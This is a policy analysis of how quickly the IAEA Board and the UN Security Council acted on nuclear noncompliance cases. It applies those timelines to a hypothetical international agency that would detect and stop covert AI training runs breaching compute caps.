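The sponsors did gain support on the Board over the 15 months. The membership changes only once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. The votes in favor rose from 19 to 21 to 23 and the abstentions fell from 12 to eight, while the votes against stayed at three. Baghaei could still correctly point out that about a third of the Board had not supported the report. But the Board had found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 by 19 votes to three, and the same votes would have been enough to report Iran to the Security Council that day, unless some of the 19 had agreed to the finding only because the report would wait.

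## What the Security Council did after each report

Only the IAEA's report on Iran has led directly to UN sanctions. The Security Council imposed them in December 2006, 322 days after the Board reported Iran. North Korea faced no UN sanctions until it tested a nuclear weapon, more than 13 years after the first report, and the Council never acted on Syria.

The table counts days from the Board's decision to report.

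| Case | Board's decision to report | First Council action | First resolution | First sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 18, 1991 | August 15, 1991 (28 days) | August 15, 1991 (28 days) | In force since August 1990, over the invasion of Kuwait |
| North Korea | April 1, 1993 | April 8, 1993 (7 days) | May 11, 1993 (40 days) | October 14, 2006 (13.5 years) |
| Libya | March 10, 2004 | April 22, 2004 (43 days) | None | None |
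| Iran, first case | February 4, 2006 | March 29, 2006 (53 days) | July 31, 2006 (177 days) | December 23, 2006 (322 days) |
| Syria | June 9, 2011 | None | None | None |
| Iran, second case | September 9, 2026 | None by late October | None by late October | Old sanctions restored in September 2025, which Russia and China dispute |

A statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members, while a resolution needs a vote. To impose sanctions, the Council has to adopt a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace and lets the Council bind every UN member.

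### Iraq, where the Council went first

In Iraq's case, the Council acted before the Board did. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991. Iraq had to declare all its work related to nuclear weapons, hand its weapons-usable material over to IAEA control and accept inspections that went beyond its safeguards agreement. Heinonen notes in the UNIDIR paper that the Council requested these inspections from the Director General before the Board had ruled on Iraq's compliance.

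Inspections in May and June raised doubts about Iraq's first declaration, and Iraq amended it. Blix reported the breach to the Board on July 16, and the Board found Iraq in noncompliance two days later. On August 15 the Council condemned the breach in Resolution 707 and ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

The Board could decide this quickly because it faced few of the usual obstacles. Iraq had just lost a war and was already under sanctions, and the permanent members of the Council had agreed on the inspections before anyone knew what inspectors would find.

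### North Korea's 13 years without sanctions

On April 8, 1993, two days after Blix briefed the Council, its president issued a statement expressing concern and encouraging the IAEA to keep talking to North Korea. On May 11 the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT and to comply with its safeguards agreement, but set no deadline and imposed no penalty.

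After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. It still did not open the two suspected waste sites. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading the fuel from its newer reactor at Yongbyon without letting the agency apply its standard checks, which could have helped establish how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Board concluded in June that North Korea was "widening its non-compliance". The United States began seeking sanctions in the Council, but dropped the effort after former president Jimmy Carter returned from Pyongyang with an offer to freeze the program.

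The two countries signed the resulting Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT, freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and the related plants, and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange for light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons plutonium, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but had to do so before key nuclear components arrived.

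So North Korea could remain in noncompliance for years with American consent. One benefit of the deal was that the plutonium in the unloaded fuel stayed in storage under the agency's monitoring for eight years. But the agency never learned how much plutonium North Korea had already separated.

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. At the end of the year North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and it then announced its withdrawal from the NPT, this time effective January 2003. On February 12, 2003, the Board found North Korea "in further non-compliance" and reported it to the Council a second time. The Council adopted nothing in response, and six countries, including China and the United States, began talks instead.

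North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and accept safeguards. The Council's procedures evidently allow it to act within a week, but its members, above all China, had not wanted to after the two earlier reports.

### Iran's first case

The Council moved step by step on Iran. On March 29, 2006, its president issued a statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment and asking ElBaradei for a report within 30 days. On July 31 the Council made the suspension mandatory in Resolution 1696 and gave Iran one month. Iran refused, and on December 23 the Council adopted Resolution 1737, which banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of listed people and companies. The resolution also set up a committee to supervise the sanctions.

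According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran had no legal obligation to meet the Board's September 2005 requests to suspend enrichment, reconsider its heavy-water reactor and ratify its additional protocol. The Security Council turned such requests into legal requirements in six resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010. Iran did not comply with most of these requirements. They ended on January 16, 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal, although Iran was still enriching uranium.

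The Council's sanctions may have helped bring about that deal, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, which probably hurt its economy more.

### Libya and Syria

On April 22, 2004, the Council issued a statement welcoming Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs, and it imposed no measures. The Board had hoped for this response, since it had reported Libya for information only.

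The Board made an ordinary report on Syria, and the Council issued neither a statement nor a resolution. Russia and China had voted against the report at the Board, and either could have vetoed a Council resolution. In October 2011 they vetoed one on Syria's violent suppression of protests. No government seems to have put a resolution on the reactor to a vote, apparently because a veto was likely.

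### How a veto works

A resolution passes if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, as China did on Resolution 825. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda.

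Russia and China argue that the old UN sanctions on Iran lapsed for good on October 18, 2025, and that the Council stopped considering Iran's nuclear program that day. According to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, the United States convened a briefing on the sanctions on March 12, 2026, and Russia forced a vote on the agenda. Eleven members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes like this one, so the briefing went ahead.

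On September 17, eight days after the IAEA's report, the Council voted on an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The vote was again 11 to two, with two abstentions, but this time the two votes against were vetoes, so the draft failed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

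The other members can do little about a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within 10 working days of any veto, and it debated this veto on October 1, the last day allowed. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations. An EU representative said that no country should stop the Council from working properly. The Assembly cannot override a veto, and the debate ended with a summary for the Council.

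### Iran since the September 2026 report

The vetoes in September concerned the mechanisms of the old sanctions, and the Council did not vote on the IAEA's report. It met on October 27 to discuss Iran's nuclear program, 48 days after the Board's decision. Grossi asked Iran to give his inspectors information and access "without any further delay". Russia denied that the meeting was legal, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the report to the Council as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. The Arms Control Association had also considered Council action unlikely.

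The United States and its European allies have less need for a new sanctions resolution because they consider the six old ones to be in force again, but they have trouble enforcing them. The committee that supervises the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block its work without casting a veto. In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel of experts. The day after the Board's vote in September, they opposed an American push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). For now, the sanctions constrain Iran mainly where individual governments choose to apply them.

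Russia and China let some resolutions on Iran pass. On March 11, 2026, they abstained on Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on its Arab neighbors, and it passed with 13 votes. Those neighbors had written the draft, and 136 countries had sponsored it. Less than a month later, Russia and China vetoed another draft from the region, on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. A resolution on the nuclear program is therefore possible, but it would probably have to follow an agreement between Iran and the United States. Security Council Report considers such an agreement, endorsed by the Council, the most sustainable way out of the deadlock.

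### What the prospect of a veto does to the Board

No country has a veto on the Board, so Russia and China could not stop it from reporting Syria in 2011 or Iran in 2026. But they can veto any significant response by the Security Council.

The permanent members' votes on the IAEA Board give some idea of what the Council will do. China voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993, and the Council stopped short of sanctions. All five voted to report Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions within the year. Where both Russia and China voted no, the Council has so far adopted nothing. But the Council doesn't always act when the Board vote is unopposed. In February 2003 nobody on the Board voted against the second report on North Korea, and the Council still did nothing.

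This gives governments that want sanctions a reason to wait. Russia and China abstained when the Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005. They did not agree to report Iran to the Council until the end of January 2006, at a meeting in London where the permanent members and Germany also agreed that the Council would take no action before March. The delay before the report therefore gained the sponsors two votes they needed in the Council.

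If the two cannot be persuaded, the Board gains nothing by waiting for them. The threat of a report is also weaker, because the accused state can foresee a veto. A majority on the Board may still want to report the state to put the breach on record. The American ambassador, Wells Griffith, defended the 2026 report on roughly these grounds, saying it was needed "to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional".

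### Which states returned to compliance

In these cases, Council action and a return to compliance have rarely gone together. Syria returned to compliance without any Council action. In September 2026, the Board closed the case with a resolution declaring that Syria was no longer in noncompliance (Al-Monitor, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026). In a joint statement, the Nordic and Baltic countries credited the IAEA and the new Syrian authorities, who had "decided to turn the page" (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *IAEA Board of Governors*).

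For other states, the best evidence is often the IAEA's "broader conclusion," a yearly judgment that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency can draw this conclusion only for countries with an additional protocol. It first drew it for Romania in 2004 and for Libya in 2008. It did not draw it for Iraq in its statement for 2018, the latest that Heinonen cites, but inspectors had returned to routine yearly visits there. The Council lifted its nuclear restrictions on Iraq in December 2010, more than 19 years after the Board's finding.

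North Korea has not returned. In 2007 it let inspectors back in to monitor the shutdown of Yongbyon, but it did not allow them to verify any nuclear material, and it made them leave again in April 2009. Iran's position after 2015 was less clear. Until July 2019, official reports indicated that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal, but by then the IAEA was already asking about the uranium traces that led to the second finding.

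Romania and Syria came back into compliance under new governments, and Libya had decided to give up its program before the Board reported it. North Korea and Iran are the only two that have not returned to compliance, and the Council imposed sanctions on both for their nuclear programs. The Council had no reason to sanction a state that was already opening its sites, so this pattern doesn't show that sanctions made the two less cooperative. Iraq is the best evidence that pressure from the Council can work against an unwilling government. The Council's inspectors destroyed or removed the core of Iraq's nuclear program in the 1990s, but they had the authority of a ceasefire and the threat of renewed war behind them.

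## Why some findings took weeks and others years

After the Director General first reported a suspected breach, the Board took between one day and almost five years to make a finding. The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest, followed by two that ended without a finding. The days in parentheses are counted from the date in the column to the left.

| Case | First evidence | First report to the Board | Finding | Report to the Council | First Council action |
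|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Late April 1992 | June 16, 1992 | June 17, 1992 (1 day; chairman's statement, no resolution) | June 17, 1992 (same day) | None |
| Iraq | May 1991 | July 16, 1991 | July 18, 1991 (2 days) | July 18, 1991 (same day) | August 15, 1991 (28 days) |
| North Korea | July 1992 | February 22, 1993 | April 1, 1993 (38 days) | April 1, 1993 (same day) | April 8, 1993 (7 days) |
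| Libya | December 19, 2003 | December 22, 2003 | March 10, 2004 (79 days) | March 10, 2004 (same day) | April 22, 2004 (43 days) |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | June 6, 2003 | September 24, 2005 (841 days) | February 4, 2006 (133 days) | March 29, 2006 (53 days) |
| Syria | October 2007 | June 2, 2008 | June 9, 2011 (1,102 days) | June 9, 2011 (same day) | None |
| Iran, second case | By 2019 | Before June 19, 2020 | June 12, 2025 (at least 1,819 days) | September 9, 2026 (454 days) | None by late October 2026 |
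| South Korea | August 2004 | September 13, 2004 | None; discussion ended November 26, 2004 (74 days) | None | None |
| Egypt | 2004 | February 14, 2005 | None | None | None |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Findlay dates the first report on Iran to September 2002, which would make Iran's first case about as long as Syria's. North Korea's case took 290 days rather than 38 if counted from Blix's first inspection report, on June 15, 1992. But four findings still came within a year on either count, and the other three took more than two years.

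### Six explanations and the cases that contradict them

Whether the evidence came from the agency or from a government only partly explains how fast the agency moved. It moved faster on North Korea, where its own samples contradicted the declaration, than on Syria, where the case rested at first on an American briefing about a building that no longer existed. But Iran's second case took longer than any other, even though inspectors themselves detected the uranium traces. The source of the evidence mattered more before the first report, because governments kept what they knew about Libya and Syria from the agency for months or years.

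The accused state's behavior fits the dates better. Romania and Libya confessed, North Korea refused a formal demand outright, and the Board made all three findings within three months. Iran and Syria cooperated in part, and their cases took years. North Korea's case also moved slowly in 1992, while the country was answering some questions and offering talks. Partial cooperation causes delay because there is always another visit or document to wait for. The exception is Iraq, which also cooperated in part by amending its declaration when inspectors doubted it, but the Board found it in noncompliance two days after Blix's report.

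In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt proposes shortening such cases by treating obstruction itself as noncompliance. The rule would apply when a state, without a genuine safety reason, refuses access for more than a few days to a place the agency has a legal right to enter. He notes that refusals in Iran, North Korea and South Korea turned out to be signs of undeclared work. By this rule, Syria was in noncompliance by February 2010 at the latest, when it refused an inspection of its declared reactor in Damascus, about 15 months before Amano's decisive report.

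Clear physical evidence did not reliably speed up a finding. In North Korea's nuclear material, inspectors first found a mismatch of only 60 grams, according to Findlay, less than the 100 grams that the agency technically counts as a discrepancy. Safeguards staff debated at length whether to tell Blix at all. The evidence against Iran in November 2003 was much stronger, but the Board waited another 684 days before making its finding in September 2005. It based that finding on the breaches described in the November 2003 report, as Goldschmidt points out, so it had not been waiting for better evidence.

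The Board waited to report Iran to the Security Council while European countries negotiated with it. In October 2003, the French, German and British foreign ministers told Iran that if it kept its promises, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt says people understood this to mean that the three countries would not seek a report to the Security Council that November. Talks between Iran and the United States also help explain why the Board held back its report in June 2025. But the Syrian case took three years even though nobody seems to have been negotiating with Syria over its reactor.

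Two cases count against another plausible explanation for delay, that governments seeking a finding from a divided Board wait until they have the votes. In Iran's first case, according to Jenkins, almost all members were content to postpone the finding in November 2003, so the Board was close to united in favor of waiting. The Board was more divided over Syria than in any other case, but it still voted 16 days after Amano's report.

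The Security Council's earlier involvement probably sped up Iraq's case. Findlay writes that the Council had given the inspections to Blix personally, partly to keep the Board from interfering, because Iraq and some of its supporters had seats on the Board. But in Iran's second case, the Board took 346 days to report Iran after the Council's old sanctions returned on September 28, 2025. Romania's case was the fastest, though the Council had not been involved.

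### Waiting for the Director General's judgment

In every case but one, the Board made its finding within 19 days of receiving the Director General's overall judgment of the breach. It took one day each for Romania and North Korea, two for Iraq, 12 for Iran in 2025, 16 for Syria and 19 for Libya. The exception was Iran's first case, which took 684 days.

In the other two slow cases, therefore, most of the time passed before anyone gave the Board such a judgment. In Syria's case, the Secretariat kept hoping for better evidence. In Iran's second case, the Board spent more than four years calling on Iran to cooperate before it asked for a comprehensive assessment in November 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Grossi delivered it about six months later.

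This pattern may make the Board look more decisive than it was. Before a Director General commits himself in writing, his staff brief the governors informally. Findlay notes that these briefings help the Director General gauge whether the Board would accept a formal conclusion of noncompliance. If he expects resistance, he can withhold his judgment. Some of the quick votes may have only confirmed what governments had already agreed.

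Deadlines seem to have helped too. In February 1993 the Board gave Blix one month to report back on North Korea, and it found the country in noncompliance the day after he reported. In June 2004 the Board only acknowledged ElBaradei's view that the questions about Iran should be closed "within the next few months", and it took another 15 months to find Iran in noncompliance. Goldschmidt thinks that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to provide access and information, and then had the Director General request a special inspection.

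### The falling share of yes votes

Findlay charted the votes on four findings (Iraq, North Korea, Iran in 2005 and Syria) and found that support fell each time. The chart omits Libya, apparently because the Board adopted that resolution without a vote. The table below begins with North Korea and adds the later votes on Iran, including the 2006 vote to report it.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained or did not vote | Yes votes as a share of all 35 members | Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes |
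|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, finding, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 5 | 80% | 93% |
| Iran, finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 63% | 96% |
| Iran, report, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 77% | 90% |
| Syria, finding and report, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 12 | 49% | 74% |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 13 | 54% | 86% |
| Iran, demand for access, November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 13 | 54% | 86% |
| Iran, demand for access, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 11 | 60% | 88% |
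| Iran, report, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 9 | 66% | 88% |

Support was lowest for the finding on Syria and has partly recovered since. The 2025 finding on Iran still had less support than the 2005 finding, and the September 2026 report had less than the 2006 report.

Findlay sees the decline as evidence that the Board has become more politicized, largely because of a split between Western countries and the Non-Aligned Movement. In his later article, he adds that the cases have become more technical, the data more ambiguous, and the accused states more willing to support one another, as Iran and Syria did. These changes may lead governors to "find refuge in abstention". The last two columns support this explanation. Most of the decline came from members that did not take a side, and in every vote except the one on Syria, at least 86 percent of the members that took a side voted yes.

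The cases with the fewest yes votes were also the slowest, but this does not prove that a divided Board caused the delay. Ambiguous evidence can both prolong an investigation and make governments reluctant to vote yes. A long case also gives the accused state more time to lobby the Board's members.

### What so few cases cannot show

Seven findings, two of them about the same country, are too few to separate the possible causes. With six explanations to choose from, some combination will fit almost any set of dates, and other explanations fit just as well. For example, each of the three findings under Blix came within 38 days of his first report on the case, and every later finding took longer. That may be due to Blix himself, to the unusual agreement among the great powers after the Cold War, or to which states happened to be caught in those years.

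The table also leaves out disputes that the agency settled before they became cases of noncompliance. In September 1981, the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan, but he did not call it a breach. Findlay writes that both governments came under political pressure and agreed to additional safeguards, and that about nine months later the Director General could report significant progress. Readers can't tell from the table how often patience works, because a dispute settled early may never reach the Board.

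### What the delays bought

In Libya, inspectors needed the two months after ElBaradei's first report to learn how old and extensive the nuclear program was. The delay did little harm because Libya was already handing over the equipment.

The 22 months after November 2003 mainly allowed time for diplomacy with Iran. Inspectors got wider access and Iran kept most of its enrichment work suspended, but critics think these gains didn't justify the delay. Goldschmidt points out that Iran had promised to suspend only "enrichment activities", while the Board had asked it to suspend all "enrichment-related activities", a much broader term. In the summer of 2004, Iran told the agency it intended to resume making centrifuge gas. That November it promised a broader suspension, but it broke that promise in August 2005.

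Christopher Ford, who attended Board meetings for the American government from 2003, is harsher. He writes in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009) that Iran used the diplomatic inaction to turn Natanz from "a hole in the ground into an operational enrichment plant". Goldschmidt thinks the Council's order to stop enriching uranium came too late. They may be right that the delay helped Iran, but Iran defied the Council's orders from 2006 on, and it may well have defied the same orders in 2003. The suspension at least restrained Iran while it lasted.

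The delay in Syria's case achieved almost nothing. The agency learned little more about Dair Alzour after the middle of 2009, Syria suspended nothing in return for the Board's patience, and there were no talks for a finding to disrupt. The agency could not know in 2008 that Syria would keep refusing to cooperate, but by late 2009 it had good reason to suspect it.

### The dispute over the Board's discretion

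Critics and defenders of the Board disagree about how much of this delay comes from its freedom to judge each case, and whether that freedom is worth the delay. The International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which had complained about the delay over Iran, wanted the IAEA to confine itself "essentially to technical criteria" and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. It also complained, in a passage Jenkins quotes in his Arms Control Association article, that the agency had set a stricter standard for a finding than its own safeguards agreements, under which being unable to rule out diversion can be enough.

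A finding has political effects even if the reasons for it are purely technical. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the finding and used it to justify war. She warns that people can mistake a finding for proof of a secret weapons program, partly because noncompliance has no agreed definition. Governments will think about such consequences before they vote, whatever criteria they have agreed on. Jenkins adds that members of both the Board and the Council take instructions from their governments, so it would be hard to leave politics to the Council and keep it out of the Board's decisions.

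Technical criteria would also have sped up some findings more than others. They would probably have produced a finding on Iran in November 2003, when the breaches were well documented. They would have saved less time on Syria, where the technical staff themselves took three years to state a conclusion.

Goldschmidt wants to make the consequences of a finding more certain. He proposes that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, before anyone knows which state it will affect. If the Board later found a state in noncompliance and the state did not cooperate, the Council would automatically adopt a second resolution at the agency's request, giving inspectors extra rights of access. The state would have 60 days to grant this access in full. If the Director General could not report that it had done so, a third resolution would order the state to suspend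 enrichment and reprocessing immediately. If it still refused, the Council would call on all countries to suspend military cooperation with it, including the supply of equipment. The extra rights of access would end once the agency concluded that the state had no undeclared material or activities.

For comparison, after the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council took 177 days to order it to suspend enrichment. Goldschmidt argues that states break the rules partly because they expect a friendly permanent member to shield them. He also argues that governments would find it easier to agree on penalties before they know who will face them. He proposes a separate standing resolution for states that withdraw from the NPT after a finding, as North Korea did. It would declare such a withdrawal a threat to international peace and have the agency seal and eventually remove the nuclear equipment and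 material the state had received under safeguards.

Ford likes the idea but sees a basic problem in how it would change the veto. One veto can now stop the Council from acting, but under a truly automatic system all five permanent members would have to agree to stop the action. The IAEA Board would then make the real decision, and Ford had watched the Board become "politicized" over Iran. He also sees no reason why Russia and China would give up their vetoes. Many developing countries might object too, since members of the Non-Aligned Movement have disputed the Council's right to make general rules, according to NTI's *UN Security Council*. Ford still supports the most modest part of the plan, the extra inspection rights. He is more skeptical of a proposal by Bennett Ramberg, another former American official, under which penalties would escalate every two weeks and end in military action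 in the ninth week.

Goldschmidt's wording also leaves it unclear how automatic the plan would be. If the Council has to adopt a new resolution at each step, a permanent member could still veto it, whatever it had promised earlier. The plan would also begin only after a finding of noncompliance, but in all three slow cases most of the delay came before the finding. It might even delay findings, because automatic penalties would give a hesitant Board member more reason to wait. Goldschmidt could reply that an accused state would cooperate sooner if it expected those penalties, but no case has tested this.

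Findlay and Jenkins defend the Board's discretion. Findlay argues that the process cannot be "machine-like and automatic", because the agency needs room for unforeseen diplomatic and technical solutions. In his Arms Control Association article, Jenkins says that discretion lets governments give a state the benefit of the doubt or make room for negotiations. He thinks the Board should treat its past decisions somewhat like case law. The states it found in noncompliance had generally hidden work related to making fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb), and there were grounds to suspect that they wanted the capacity to build weapons. The Board did not insist on proof. Jenkins fears that a precise definition of noncompliance would backfire, because a majority could claim that a dangerous breach fell outside it.

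He also opposes leaving findings to the Director General, who might seem more neutral than the Board, because ElBaradei, who held the office in 2005, would probably not have found Iran noncompliant that year. This is a good argument against relying on one official, but it depends heavily on who holds the office. Blix, as Director General, called North Korea's conduct noncompliance a day before the Board did. The argument also doesn't address the commission's request, which was for technical criteria and not for a Director General with the power to decide.

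The case-law idea is weakened, as Jenkins partly concedes, because the Board does not spell out its reasons. Governments can therefore interpret the same precedent differently, as they have with South Korea. Precedents also give little guidance on timing, so the Board could follow every earlier decision and still take three years over a case like Syria's.

A deadline could leave intact much of what Findlay and Jenkins value. In 1993, Blix's report was due on a fixed date. The Board was still free to decide either way, but North Korea could not delay the decision by offering another round of talks.

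## How fast an AI agency would have to act

The largest AI models with published figures took about three months to train, so an AI agency would have roughly that long from the start of a secret training run to stop it. The Security Council adopted a resolution within about three months of the first report to the IAEA's Board only in the cases of Iraq and North Korea.

### What an AI agency would check

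Specialized chips train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a huge body of data. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or training compute. Many proposals would have an AI agency verify a cap on training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for choosing this measure. Large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations, but it relies on figures that developers report themselves.

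*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a much stricter cap. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

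A covert training run is a secret run that breaches such a limit. It could take place in a declared data center whose operator claims that the chips are only answering users' questions, or in an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organization RAND, treats the two cases as separate problems for inspectors. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

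### The IAEA's deadlines for detection

The IAEA also plans its inspections around how quickly a state could make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. An earlier edition of the glossary sets a goal for how quickly the IAEA should detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of material.

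| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit a plant, and the agency can relax them for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared material. They apply only to detection, and there are no comparable goals for how soon the Board should make a finding or the Security Council should respond.

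In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) found it puzzling that the goal for metal is a month when a state could finish the parts in 10 days. He argued that even a month is too short for the staff to write a report and the Board to take it to the Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. North Korea's case supports his argument, because the finding alone took more than a month.

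An AI agency that copied the IAEA's approach would have the same problem. If it set its detection goal equal to the length of a training run, it could meet the goal and still learn of the run only on its last day. The goal would have to be the length of the run minus the time governments need to decide and act.

### A condition for stopping a run in time

The agency can stop a covert run before it ends only if

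L > D + F + R + A

L is the length of the run in days. D is the time from the start of the run until the agency's governing body hears of it, F is the time from then to a finding, and R is the time from the finding to a report to the Security Council. A is the time from the report to an action that stops the chips.

Suppose a run lasts 100 days, and the agency detects it on the first day and tells its governing body at once, so D is about zero. At the pace of the North Korean case, F is 38 days, R is zero, and the Council adopts its first resolution 40 days later. The resolution therefore comes after 78 days, with 22 days of the run left. But the resolution of May 1993 only called on North Korea to comply, and North Korea did not. A government that ignored a similar resolution about AI would finish its run on schedule.

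| Pace | First report to the Board until the Council's response | Run detected on day one | Run detected after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 30 days (resolution) | 70 days left | 40 days left |
| North Korea | 78 days (resolution) | 22 days left | 8 days too late |
| Libya | 122 days (statement) | 22 days too late | 52 days too late |
| Syria | 1,102 days (finding alone) | 1,002 days too late | 1,032 days too late |

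The pace of the Iraq case would be fast enough even if detection came late, but the Security Council had already ordered those inspections as part of a ceasefire, and an AI agency could not count on having such an order.

The table also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that staff report what they find immediately, whereas the IAEA's staff first questioned North Korea for about seven months. At that pace, a 100-day run would be over before the governors heard of it. The second is that the Council's first response is effective. The Council took 322 days to impose sanctions on Iran, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

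### How long training runs last

Developers have reported training times close to 100 days. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, xAI trained Grok 3 in 90 days and LG trained EXAONE 4.0 in 133, both released in 2025. The figures for some earlier large models are similar, with 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 89 for the largest Llama 3.1.

Evidence from 2026 is thinner, because the leading companies usually keep the details of their training secret. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, possibly by 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A nine-month run would leave time for a response even at the IAEA's pace in the Libya case, though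 not at its pace in the Syria case. However, training time did not grow this way among the four largest models mentioned above. Grok 3 took slightly less time to train than GPT-4 had two years earlier.

A violator can also choose the length of a run, within limits. EXAONE 4.0 needed less than a hundredth of the operations that Grok 3 did and still took longer, presumably because LG used far fewer chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the length of a run in days is roughly

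L = C / (N × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of H100s, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 116 days on 25,000 H100s and 29 days on 100,000. A government that expected inspectors would have a reason to use more chips and finish sooner, although a larger site is easier to find.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted requires approval for any run above 10^22 operations. By the same formula, a secret run on 10,000 H100s would pass that level and violate the treaty in less than an hour, so the agency would not have to wait for the run to reach the cap.

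### How soon the agency would notice

In a declared data center, detection could be very fast. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, creating a pattern in the building's power use that an outside meter can detect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal training that an operator had disguised as ordinary use. The method caught most long disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. On the same chips, that would stretch a 100-day run to 193 days, giving the agency much longer to respond.

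This result depends on having a trustworthy meter in the building. The false-alarm rate also matters, because a governing body that has seen several false alarms will probably want to investigate the next alarm at length. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured this rate for power monitoring. The October study used a statistical test that limits false alarms however long it runs, but only if the inspectors have described normal use correctly. Counting operations on the chips would give firmer evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that this method would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

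Detecting hidden data centers would be much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out even a secret site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, although one that large would be difficult to conceal. One check is to count chips. According to the study, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but a secret site with 25,000 chips would need only a fortieth of them.

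Electricity use is another clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 25,000 would draw about 33 megawatts. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023, so a site of this size would not stand out by its power use alone. A government could also generate the power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than enough. This clue gets weaker every year because newer chips do more work per watt.

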